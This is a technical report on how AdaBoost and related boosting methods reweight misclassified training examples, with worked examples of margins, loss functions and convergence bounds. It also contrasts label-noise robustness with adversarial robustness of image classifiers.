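# Reweighting misclassified training examples in boosting, and its effect on robustness

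## Weak classifiers, weighted votes and margins

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many inaccurate classifiers into one accurate classifier. A boosting algorithm trains the classifiers one after another. After each round, it puts more weight on the training examples that the newest classifier got wrong, so that errors on them count more in training the next one. The final prediction is a vote of all the classifiers. Boosting came out of learning theory around 1990 and is still widely used. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which practitioners run on tabular data, are all boosting algorithms (Høgsgaard, *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, 2026).

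Putting more weight on misclassified examples makes sense when they lie near the true border between two classes. But the weight update treats mislabeled examples in the same way.

### Training on weighted examples

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. In the binary case there are two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, which might stand for spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm receives $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a recorded label $y_i$, and returns a classifier. Its training error is the share of those examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong on separate examples from the same source, and this is the number that matters in use. (Theorists call the underlying probability of a mistake the generalization error.)

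Training error and error on new examples can be far apart. A classifier that memorises the training set has zero training error but may do no better than chance on new examples. This risk usually grows with the richness of the class of rules that the algorithm can choose from. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that cut a line at one point and call one side positive can produce all four labellings of two points, but they cannot label three points plus, minus, plus in order along the line, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

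Ordinarily every training example counts equally, but boosting gives example $i$ a weight $D(i)$, with the weights summing to 1. A classifier's weighted error is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. Suppose a classifier misses two of ten examples that each have weight 0.1, so its weighted error is 0.2. If the weights of the two missed examples rise to 0.25 each and those of the other eight fall to 0.0625 each, the same classifier has a weighted error of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

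An algorithm can train on weighted examples in two ways. If it minimises a loss (a numerical penalty for bad predictions), it can multiply each example's penalty by that example's weight. If it can't use weights directly, Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, recommend resampling, where a new training set is drawn at random according to the weights and the algorithm trains on that set as usual. An example with weight 0.25 then appears about 25 times in every 100 draws.

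### Weak learners

A weak learner is a training procedure that does slightly better than guessing however the examples are weighted. In Høgsgaard's formal version, the procedure receives any weights $D$ over the training examples and returns a classifier $h$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i:\,h(x_i)\neq y_i} D(i)\;\le\;\tfrac12-\gamma .$$

The number $\gamma>0$ is the advantage. With $\gamma=0.05$, the weighted error is at most 45 percent. Some papers instead report the edge, which is accuracy minus error and equals $2\gamma$. A typical weak learner might search for the best decision tree with a single split. Authors often use "weak learner" for both the procedure and the classifier it produces. In this report, the weak learner is the procedure, and each classifier in the final vote is a member.

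The definition is demanding because it covers any weighting of the training examples. A fixed classifier that is right on 90 percent of the examples does not qualify, because all the weight could be on the other 10 percent. The procedure has to find a new classifier that works for the new weights. Sometimes none exists. If the training set contains the same input twice with opposite labels, and each copy carries half the weight, every classifier has a weighted error of exactly one half.

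### From a question to AdaBoost

At the end of the 1980s, Kearns and Valiant introduced weak learning in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* to show that, for some classes of functions, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing. Such an algorithm would also break encryption schemes such as RSA. Their definition left open whether a class that can be learned efficiently with accuracy slightly better than guessing can also be learned efficiently to any desired accuracy.

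In the class project *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, Kearns (1988) named this the hypothesis boosting problem and showed that the most natural solution, running the weak learner many times on the same distribution of examples and taking a majority vote, can fail. His counterexample uses inputs of five bits, which are positive exactly when the first bit is 1. The learner starts with the rule "all five bits must be 1". It deletes a bit from the rule whenever a positive example has a 0 there, and it stops once the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positive examples. Kearns let 51 percent of the positive examples be 10111, 24 percent 11011, 24 percent 11101, and the last 1 percent 11110. A run typically sees 10111 first, deletes the second bit, and stops because the rule now accepts 51 percent. Almost every run ends with a rule that still requires the fifth bit to be 1, so the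 majority rejects 11110 no matter how many runs vote, and the error stays at 1 percent or more.

Kearns also showed why a weak learner's guarantee has to cover every weighting of the examples. Suppose 1 percent of the positive examples are copies of one special point, 1 percent of the negative examples are copies of another, and classifying the rest requires solving a number-theoretic problem that cryptographers assume is intractable. A learner that memorises the two special points and guesses at random elsewhere is right 50.5 percent of the time, and no efficient learner can do noticeably better. A small advantage on one fixed distribution therefore cannot always be boosted to high accuracy. Kearns ended with three candidate algorithms that train each run on the failures of earlier runs, and said he would next try to discredit them or prove one correct.

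Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that weak and strong learning are equivalent, using a construction with three classifiers. The weak learner produces $h_1$ from the original examples. A filter then selects each training example for $h_2$ by flipping a coin. On heads it draws examples until it finds one that $h_1$ classifies correctly, and on tails until it finds one that $h_1$ misclassifies. Like the classifier with the shifted weights above, $h_1$ is right half the time on the filtered examples, so any advantage $h_2$ has there must come from something $h_1$ missed. The learner then trains $h_3$ only on examples where $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree, and the final prediction is the majority vote of the three classifiers.

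If each of the three has error at most $e$ on its own stream, the vote has error at most $3e^2-2e^3$. For $e=0.4$ that is about 0.35, a modest gain for three classifiers. Because the trio is itself a learner, the construction can be applied to it again. Repeating it four more times lowers the bound to 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and then 0.03, using up to $3^5=243$ weak classifiers.

Yoav Freund soon found a much more efficient method, boost-by-majority, but it required the user to know the advantage $\gamma$ in advance. In practice nobody does, and the advantage varies from one weighting to the next. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, removed this requirement with AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting". AdaBoost measures the weighted error of each new classifier and uses it to set both that classifier's vote and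 the next round's example weights. Its guarantee therefore improves with every good classifier, whereas the guarantees for the earlier algorithms depended only on the least accurate one. The work won Freund and Schapire the Gödel Prize in 2003.

### The vote and its margin

The product of all this is a voting classifier. If the members are $h_1,\dots,h_T$ and member $t$ has vote weight $\alpha_t\ge 0$, the voting classifier predicts the sign of

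$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}.$$

Researchers most often compare boosting with bagging, another voting method. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) draws many training sets of the original size at random with replacement, trains one classifier on each, and gives them equal votes. This helps when the training procedure is unstable, meaning that small changes in the data produce quite different classifiers. Bagging does not use information about which examples earlier classifiers got wrong, so its classifiers can all be trained at the same time, while each classifier in boosting depends on the ones before it.

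The margin of an example is the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one, which is $y f(x)$ in the notation above. If five members have equal votes and four are right, the right label gets 0.8 of the vote and the wrong label 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. Margins run from $-1$, when every member is wrong, to $1$, when every member is right, and the voting classifier is correct exactly when the margin is positive. The margin depends on the members' weights as well as how many are right. If the wrong member held 0.6 of the vote and the other four held 0.1 each, the margin would be $0.4-0.6=-0.2$ and the classifier would be wrong, even though four of its five members were right. With more than two labels, *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) subtracts the largest share received by any single wrong label.

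A large margin means the result would stay the same even if some members changed their votes. At a margin of 0.6, members with 0.3 of the total vote would have to switch sides to produce a tie. Training error doesn't measure this, since a narrow win and a unanimous one count the same.

To describe a whole training set, researchers use the minimum margin, which is the smallest margin of any training example, or the margin distribution, which gives the fraction of examples whose margin is at most $\theta$ for each value of $\theta$. For example, if four examples have margins 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, the minimum margin is 0.2, and three quarters of the examples have margins of at most 0.6. At $\theta=0$, the distribution equals the training error if ties count as mistakes. One reason to look at the whole distribution is that the minimum margin depends on a single example, which may be an outlier.

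The margin of a vote measures agreement among its members, whereas in other parts of machine learning "margin" means the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the border where the predicted label changes. Members can agree completely on an input right beside that boundary. Suppose all five members look at the same feature and answer $+1$ when it exceeds 0.50. A positive example with the value 0.51 has margin 1, the highest possible. Lowering the feature by 0.02 switches all five votes and changes the margin to $-1$.

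### Two meanings of robustness

That example had a correct label but lay close to a decision boundary. An example can also lie far from any boundary and have a wrong label. "Robustness" can mean resistance to either problem. A training procedure is robust to label noise if it still returns a good classifier for ordinary test inputs when some of its training labels are wrong. A trained classifier is adversarially robust if it still gives the right answer when someone alters its inputs at test time. Such alterations can cause errors even when every training label is correct.

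A method can be robust to label noise without being robust to adversarial attacks, and vice versa. The two goals call for opposite kinds of reweighting. When labels are noisy, the examples that keep gaining weight may be the ones to ignore, whereas the natural plan against an attacker is to put extra weight on the examples that the attacker can push across the decision boundary.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within a fixed size limit, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. For images, a common limit lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attack one network for small colour photographs at $\varepsilon=0.031$. Pixel values there run from 0 to 1, so this is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.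 An example's robust margin is its smallest margin over all permitted perturbations. In the five-member example, the robust margin is $-1$ once the limit reaches 0.01, because the feature can then fall to 0.50, which no longer exceeds the threshold.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 300 of those, its accuracy is 80 percent and its robust accuracy is 50 percent. The attack has to be reported with the result, because a weak attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist and so make the classifier look more robust than it is.

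The usual attack on neural networks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit, and computes how the network's loss $L$ responds to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel one small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the permitted region, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point, an operation written $\Pi$, and repeats:

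$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the same procedure the core of a defence. Ordinary training looks for network parameters $\theta$ with a low average loss on the training examples. Their version of adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

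$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. In practice PGD stands in for the inner maximum. At each training step it computes fresh perturbations against the network as it currently is, and the network then trains on the perturbed images. The contrast with boosting is neat: boosting leaves the inputs alone and changes their weights, while adversarial training leaves the weights alone and changes the inputs.

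PGD remains the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), but it can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network's output scores are very large, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the network passes the test only because its scores are large.

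Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, also uses the network's gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack. It became widely used, and by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models.

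## How AdaBoost and related schemes weight training examples

AdaBoost uses two formulas, one to set the vote of each new ensemble member and one to update the example weights. Many later schemes, including some aimed at adversarial perturbations, change only one of them.

### One round of AdaBoost

At the start, all $n$ training examples have the same weight, $D_1(i)=1/n$. In Høgsgaard's statement of the algorithm, round $t$ then has four steps:

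1. The weak learner receives the examples with weights $D_t$ and returns a member $h_t$, which answers $+1$ or $-1$ for every input.
2. AdaBoost computes the member's weighted error $\epsilon_t$.
3. AdaBoost gives the member the vote weight $\alpha_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t}$.
4. AdaBoost computes the weights for the next round, $D_{t+1}(i)=D_t(i)\,e^{-\alpha_t y_i h_t(x_i)}/Z_t$.

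After $T$ rounds, the final classifier predicts the sign of $\sum_t\alpha_t h_t(x)$.

A member with a weighted error of 0.5 has a vote of zero. The vote rises to 0.10 at an error of 0.45, 0.42 at 0.3, and 1.10 at 0.1.

In the exponent in step 4, the product $y_i h_t(x_i)$ is $+1$ when the member classifies example $i$ correctly and $-1$ when it does not. AdaBoost therefore multiplies the weight of each correctly classified example by $e^{-\alpha_t}$ and the weight of each misclassified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$. It then divides every weight by the normaliser $Z_t$, the sum of the new weights, so that they sum to 1 again.

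### Why the missed examples hold half of the new weight

Before the update, the missed examples hold a total weight of $\epsilon$ and the others hold $1-\epsilon$. The choice of vote means that $e^{\alpha}=\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$. After the multiplication, the two totals are

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}=\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\epsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}=\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}.$$

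AdaBoost's exponential update gives the misclassified and correctly classified examples equal total weight. The normalizer is therefore $Z=2\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the weak learner's weighted error, and each group has exactly half of the weight after normalization. One can compute a round by hand without exponentials by dividing the weight of each misclassified example by $2\epsilon$ and every other weight by $2(1-\epsilon)$.

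After AdaBoost reweights the examples, the latest classifier has a weighted error of exactly one half, so a weak learner that always does better than chance can't return the same classifier twice in a row. Schapire's three-classifier construction achieved the same effect with its coin-flipping filter. But an older classifier may have a low error again a few rounds later, and the weak learner can then return it.

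After each round, AdaBoost reweights the training examples so that those the latest classifier misclassified hold half of the total weight, however many there are. If a classifier misclassifies ten of 1,000 equally weighted examples, the weight of each of the ten rises from 0.001 to 0.05.

Breiman (1998), in *Arcing Classifiers*, measured how large these jumps get in practice. His version of the update multiplies only the weights of missed examples, by $\beta=(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$, and leaves the others alone until he normalises. This gives the same weights as the standard update, because only the ratio between missed and correct examples matters. At $\epsilon=0.3$, $\beta$ is 7/3. But Breiman boosted decision trees with many splits, which had very low weighted errors, and $\beta$ averaged 103 on a breast cancer data set and 145,000 on one called Shuttle. He trained each tree on a random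 sample drawn according to the weights. With equal weights, such a sample contains about 63 percent of the examples at least once. Under AdaBoost the average was 13 percent on the breast cancer data, or about 90 examples per tree, and 3.4 percent on Shuttle.

The formulas break down in two cases. If a member makes no weighted error, its vote is infinite. If its error exceeds one half, its vote is negative, which in a two-class problem just reverses its answers, as Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) point out in *Additive Logistic Regression*. In both cases, Breiman reset all the weights to equal and continued. With trees, he needed to do this on only one data set, which had 19 classes. He needed it far more often with linear discriminant analysis, a method that fits one simple boundary and barely responds to changes in the training data. It kept misclassifying the same examples, and their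 weight grew until the error passed one half, about once every five to nine rounds. Boosting did little to reduce its test error, which rose from 25.8 to 26.6 percent on heart disease data and fell from 42.2 to 40.6 percent on glass samples.

### Ten points and three rounds

In an example with ten training points and three rounds, each member misses three points that the others get right. The first misses points 1 to 3, the second 4 to 6, and the third 7 to 9.

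In round one, each of the ten points weighs 1/10 and the classifier misses three, so its error is 3/10 and its vote is $\tfrac12\ln\frac73\approx0.42$. The update raises the weight of each missed point to $\frac{1}{10}\div\frac{6}{10}=\frac16$ and lowers the weight of each of the other seven to $\frac{1}{10}\div\frac{14}{10}=\frac1{14}$.

The second member also misses three points, 4 to 6, which weigh 1/14 each. Its error is 3/14 and its vote is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{11}{3}\approx0.65$. The weights of points 4 to 6 then rise to 1/6 each, those of points 1 to 3 fall to 7/66, and those of the remaining four fall to 1/22. The third member misses three of those four, so its error is 3/22 and its vote is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{19}{3}\approx0.92$.

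| Points | Missed in | Weight in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After round 3 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | round 1 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.061 | 0.58 |
| 4–6 | round 2 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.096 | 0.35 |
| 7–9 | round 3 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.08 |
| 10 | never | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 1 |

Each of the three members classifies seven of the ten points correctly, but the third has more than twice the vote of the first because it is right on the six points that had become heavily weighted. The combined vote classifies all ten points correctly, since no point was missed twice and no member holds more than half of the total vote. The vote is close on points 7 to 9, which the third member misclassifies, because that member holds 46 percent of the total.

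The last two columns show that examples with smaller margins have larger weights. This holds for any run of AdaBoost, and an exact formula describes the relationship.

### The weight as a function of the margin

Each update multiplies the old weight by an exponential and divides by $Z_t$. Writing out all $T$ updates in a row, as Divol, in *Boosting algorithms*, does, turns the product of exponentials into the exponential of a sum:

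$$D_{T+1}(i)=\frac1n\cdot\frac{e^{-\alpha_1y_ih_1(x_i)}}{Z_1}\cdots\frac{e^{-\alpha_Ty_ih_T(x_i)}}{Z_T}=\frac{\exp\big(-y_i\sum_t\alpha_th_t(x_i)\big)}{n\,Z_1\cdots Z_T}.$$

The sum in the exponent is the vote before anyone divides it by the total $A=\sum_t\alpha_t$. So the exponent equals $-A$ times the margin of example $i$. The denominator is the same for every example, which leaves

$$D_{T+1}(i)\;\propto\;\exp(-A\times\text{margin}_i).$$

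Schapire and colleagues draw the consequence that in every round AdaBoost puts the most weight on the examples whose margins are smallest so far.

The same formula can be written in terms of misses. If the members that missed example $i$ have a combined vote of $M_i$, then its margin is $(A-2M_i)/A$, and its weight is proportional to $e^{2M_i}$. Because $e^{2\alpha_t}=(1-\epsilon_t)/\epsilon_t$, each miss multiplies the weight by that member's ratio of weighted accuracy to weighted error. In the example, points 1 to 3 end up with 7/3 times the weight of point 10, points 4 to 6 with 11/3 times and points 7 to 9 with 19/3 times. A miss by a more accurate member therefore raises the weight more. Once the votes are known, the rounds in which the misses occurred make no difference.

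The factor $A$ grows with every round, so the weights become increasingly sensitive to the margin. Suppose every member has a weighted error of 0.3. With five members, margins of 0.2 and 0.6 correspond to two misses and one miss, and the first example weighs 7/3 times as much as the second. With 50 members, the same margins correspond to 20 and 10 misses, and the ratio is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. After many rounds, most examples with large margins have almost no weight. Friedman and colleagues therefore leave the lowest-weight examples out of a round's training, which often cuts computation by a factor of 10 to 50.

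Breiman observed the effect before he could explain it. In runs of 1,000 rounds, he plotted how often the ensemble's classifiers misclassified each example against how often that example appeared in a training set. The curve rose sharply and then flattened, instead of rising steadily as he had expected. Examples that appeared often all had roughly the same misclassification rate.

In his explanation, an example misclassified by a fraction $r$ of the classifiers after $K$ rounds has a weight proportional to $\beta^{Kr}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. For large $K$, only examples with $r$ very near the highest value keep any noticeable weight. If that group is too small, trees trained on it start to misclassify other examples, whose $r$ then rises until they join the group. Theorists describe the same balance as a game between the weights and the classifiers. On an artificial data set of 300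 examples, about 40 percent appeared in very few of the 10,000 training sets.

Examples with high weights are not always the ones nearest the true border. Breiman checked this with two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in 20 dimensions, where the best border is the plane midway between them and he could compute each training point's distance from it. Points near the plane tended to have a higher average weight, but the relation was noisy, and he couldn't identify what else affected the weights. Such noise is possible because a point's weight depends only on which members of the ensemble misclassified it. Trees split on one feature at a time and approximate a slanted plane poorly, so they may well misclassify some points that are not close to it.

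### Counting the misses directly

Breiman suspected that AdaBoost worked because it kept raising the weight of the examples missed most often, and that the exact formulas hardly mattered. To test this, he tried very simple rules that made the weight of example $i$ proportional to $1+m_i^h$, where $m_i$ is the number of classifiers in the ensemble so far that have missed it. He tried $h=1$, 2 and 4 on an artificial data set and kept 4, which did best, but did not try higher powers. He called the result arc-x4, after "arcing", his word for adaptive resampling and combining. Every classifier has an equal vote, and a miss adds one to $m_i$ however accurate the classifier was.

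Weights grow very differently under the two rules. If every AdaBoost member has an error of 0.3, the weights of two examples compare as follows.

| Misses of the two examples | Weight ratio under AdaBoost | Weight ratio under arc-x4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | 5.4 | 41 |
| 6 against 2 | 30 | 76 |
| 9 against 3 | 161 | 80 |
| 30 against 10 | about 23 million | 81 |

In the first rounds, arc-x4 shifts weight toward misclassified examples more strongly than AdaBoost does. Later, when one example has been misclassified three times as often as another, the ratio of their weights levels off at 81 under arc-x4 but keeps growing with the difference in misses under AdaBoost. This is consistent with Breiman's measurements, in which weights changed far less from round to round under arc-x4, and the examples' average weights covered a range two to three times as wide under AdaBoost.

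The test errors were nevertheless close. Breiman compared the two rules on eleven data sets, with 50 trees in each vote (100 for the digits). These are five of the eleven, with test errors in percent:

| Data set | AdaBoost | arc-x4 | Bagging | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 22.0 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Diabetes | 26.6 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| Breast cancer | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
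| Letters | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 27.1 |

Arc-x4 was slightly better on five of the six smaller sets, and AdaBoost was better on all five larger ones. Both beat bagging on nearly every set. The main exception was the diabetes data, where AdaBoost did worse than a single tree.

This is decent evidence for Breiman's suspicion. He had chosen the power 4 on data outside the comparison, so tuning can't explain the match. But the comparison covers only one kind of ensemble member and at most 100 rounds. AdaBoost's lead on the larger sets also suggests that the formula matters a little.

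Breiman also tested whether the random draws contributed anything by giving the weights directly to the tree-growing procedure instead of sampling with them. The error was lower on six of the eleven data sets and higher on five. Unlike bagging, which relies entirely on random draws to make its trees differ, AdaBoost gets enough variety from the changing weights alone.

### AdaBoost as minimisation of a loss

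Breiman called arc-x4 "an ad hoc invention", whereas AdaBoost's formulas all follow from the aim of reducing the average exponential loss on the training set. Let $F(x)=\sum_t\alpha_th_t(x)$ be the vote so far, not divided by the total vote weight $A$, and call $yF(x)$ the score of an example. The score is positive when the vote is right, and it equals $A$ times the margin. The exponential loss of an example is $e^{-yF(x)}$. This is always positive, and at least 1 whenever the vote is wrong, so the average loss is never lower than the training error.

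Now add one more member $h$ with a vote of $c$. The loss of each example changes by a factor of $e^{-c}$ if $h$ is right about it and $e^{c}$ if $h$ is wrong. Since AdaBoost's weights are proportional to the current losses, the average loss changes by the factor

$$(1-\epsilon)\,e^{-c}+\epsilon\,e^{c},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the weighted error of $h$. For any positive $c$, this factor is smallest for the member with the lowest weighted error, which is what AdaBoost asks of the weak learner. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

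$$\epsilon\,e^{c}=(1-\epsilon)\,e^{-c},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

This is AdaBoost's vote. Under the condition on the left, the missed and the correct examples carry equal weight after the update, so the half-and-half rule follows from minimizing the factor. At the minimum the factor equals $Z_t$, so the average loss after $T$ rounds is $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T$. In the ten-point example this is $0.917\times0.821\times0.686\approx0.52$, although the training error is already zero.

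Friedman and colleagues describe AdaBoost as stagewise fitting of an additive model, which is a sum of simple functions. Each stage adds one function and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Breiman, and Schapire with Yoram Singer, had already worked out parts of this. Friedman and colleagues added the link to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a label.

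AdaBoost doesn't go back and change earlier terms, so the final votes may not be the best ones for its members, as the ten points show. The three members are interchangeable, since each misses three points that the other two get right, and their votes differ only because of the order of the rounds. These unequal votes leave three points with a margin of 0.08, while equal votes would give points 1 to 9 a margin of 1/3 each. Splitting the same total vote equally would also lower the average loss from 0.52 to 0.48. AdaBoost can increase the first member's vote only if the weak learner returns that member again.

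Friedman and colleagues also studied two versions whose members return a real number instead of $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose positive examples hold 80 percent of the weight in a group of inputs that a tree treats alike. In Real AdaBoost, the member returns half the logarithm of the odds, $\tfrac12\ln4\approx0.69$. This halves the weight of the positive examples in the group and doubles that of the negative ones, so the half-and-half rule now holds inside each group. If the group is purely positive, the odds are infinite and the update breaks down. In Gentle AdaBoost, the member returns the positive share of the weight minus the negative share, here $0.8-0.2=0.6$. This never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so one round can multiply a weight by at most $e\approx2.7$ before normalisation. In tests, Gentle AdaBoost did about as well as the other versions, and often better when large updates made them unstable.

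### Exponential and logistic weights

Under exponential loss, the weight of an example grows without limit as its score falls. Other losses give other weights, because the weight of an example is the slope of its loss, meaning how much the loss would fall if the score rose a little. Friedman and colleagues compare exponential loss with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-2yF(x)})$, the one behind logistic regression. Its slope is

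$$\frac{2}{1+e^{2yF(x)}},$$

which can never exceed 2.

| Score $yF(x)$ | Exponential weight | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| −3 | 20 | 2.0 |
| −5 | 148 | 2.0 |

Exponential and logistic loss are almost the same near a score of zero, apart from a constant, but they differ for badly misclassified examples. Under exponential loss, an example with a score of −5 weighs 148 times as much as one exactly on the decision boundary. Under logistic loss, it weighs only twice as much.

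The levelling-off of weights under logistic loss does not change the relative weights of two copies of one input with opposite labels. Their scores are $s$ and $-s$, so the ratio of their weights is $e^{2s}$ under both losses. If nine out of ten copies are positive, both losses are lowest at the same vote, $F=\tfrac12\ln9\approx1.10$, where the one negative copy weighs nine times as much as each positive copy and so holds half of the weight at that input. Logistic loss does reduce the weight that a badly missed example takes away from examples near other parts of the border.

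Friedman and colleagues built a boosting algorithm on logistic loss and called it LogitBoost. It keeps an estimate $p$ of the probability that the label is positive, and in each round it fits a member to numerical targets by weighted least squares. With $y^*$ equal to 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, the target and weight are

$$z=\frac{y^*-p}{p(1-p)},\qquad w=p(1-p).$$

For a positive example with $p=0.01$, LogitBoost uses a weight of only 0.0099 but a target of 100. The example's influence on the fit depends on their product, $y^*-p=0.99$, which can never exceed 1 in size. Targets this large cause numerical trouble, so Friedman and colleagues cap them at a value between 2 and 4. With a cap of 4, the same example's product drops from 0.99 to about 0.04. The cap therefore also makes LogitBoost somewhat more like schemes that deliberately limit the influence of badly misclassified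 examples.

LogitBoost and AdaBoost gave nearly identical results in the two-class tests by Friedman and colleagues. The two losses differ much only when some examples have large negative scores, and few examples do on most training sets, so the similar results are less surprising than they might seem from the table of weights.

Neither weight reaches zero, however high the score. AdaBoost therefore keeps reweighting after the vote classifies every training example correctly. In the ten-point example, the training error was zero after round three, and points 7 to 9, with a margin of 0.08, held half of the weight for round four.

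## How reweighting changes the margins over many rounds

After three rounds on the ten points, the smallest margin is 0.08, although equal votes would raise it to 1/3. Further rounds of AdaBoost move the votes toward that result. On other data sets, AdaBoost does not reach the best possible vote.

### A game between weights and votes

Boosting can be described as a zero-sum game between two players. The first spreads weight over the training examples, and the second picks a classifier from those the weak learner can return. The score is the classifier's edge, the weight of the examples it gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong. The first player wants a low score and the second wants a high one. The second player may also mix classifiers in fixed proportions, which is equivalent to a weighted vote.

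Let $M_{ij}$ be $+1$ if classifier $j$ is right on example $i$ and $-1$ if it is wrong. For example weights $d$ and vote shares $\lambda$, the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} d_i\,M_{ij}\,\lambda_j .$$

If we sum over the examples first, this is an average of the classifiers' edges. If we sum over the classifiers first, it is an average of the examples' margins. An average lies between the smallest and the largest of its terms, so the minimum margin of any vote is at most the largest edge under any weighting. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that when both players do their best, the two sides meet:

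$$\min_d\max_j\sum_i d_iM_{ij}\;=\;\max_\lambda\min_i\sum_j M_{ij}\lambda_j\;=\;\rho .$$

For every weighting of the training examples, a weak learner with advantage $\gamma$ finds a classifier with an edge of at least $2\gamma$. By the minimax theorem, some weighted vote of these classifiers therefore gives every training example a margin of at least $2\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the right label gets at least 60 percent of that vote on every training example, although each classifier may be wrong on 40 percent of the example weight.

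For the ten points and their three members, $\rho$ is exactly 1/3. Equal votes give a minimum margin of 1/3. If points 1 to 9 each have weight 1/9, every member classifies six of them correctly and three incorrectly, so each has an edge of 1/3 and no choice of votes can give a larger minimum margin.

The theorem guarantees that a good vote exists but does not show how to find it. AdaBoost was not designed to find it either, since its formulas come from the exponential loss, which can be close to zero while the minimum margin is far below $\rho$.

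### How fast the small margins disappear

Schapire and colleagues proved that AdaBoost increases margins. Their proof takes a few lines and uses the exponential loss from the previous section.

Let $A$ be the total vote and $yF(x)$ the score of an example, which is $A$ times its margin. If the margin is at most $\theta$, the score is at most $\theta A$, so $e^{\theta A-yF(x)}$ is at least 1. For every other example this quantity is still positive. Its average over the training set is therefore at least the share of examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. The average loss after $T$ rounds is the product of the normalisers $Z_t=2\sqrt{\epsilon_t(1-\epsilon_t)}$, which gives

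$$\text{share with margin}\le\theta\;\;\le\;\;e^{\theta A}\prod_{t=1}^{T}Z_t=\prod_{t=1}^{T}2\sqrt{\epsilon_t^{\,1-\theta}(1-\epsilon_t)^{1+\theta}} .$$

Suppose every member has a weighted error of at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. For any $\theta$ below $2\gamma$, each factor in the product is then at most

$$\sqrt{(1-2\gamma)^{1-\theta}(1+2\gamma)^{1+\theta}} .$$

When this number is below 1, the share of examples with margin at or below $\theta$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n$ examples, a share below $1/n$ must be zero. For $n=1000$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound gives the following.

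| Margin $\theta$ | Largest factor per round | Rounds until every margin exceeds $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9798 | 339 |
| 0.05 | 0.9898 | 673 |
| 0.08 | 0.9958 | 1,648 |
| 0.10 | 0.99986 | about 50,000 |

The training error is zero after at most 339 rounds, and every margin is above 0.05 after at most 673. In Høgsgaard's simpler form of the second result, every margin exceeds $\gamma/2$ after $\ln(n)/\gamma^2$ rounds, which is 691 here. Doubling the training set to 2,000 examples adds only about 67 rounds to the 673.

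Between rounds 339 and 673, the training error can't fall any further, but the bound keeps improving because AdaBoost continues to reweight the examples and add ensemble members. In an experiment by Schapire and colleagues on images of letters, the training error was zero after five trees, but 7.7 percent of the examples still had margins below 0.5. After 100 trees, every example had a margin above 0.5.

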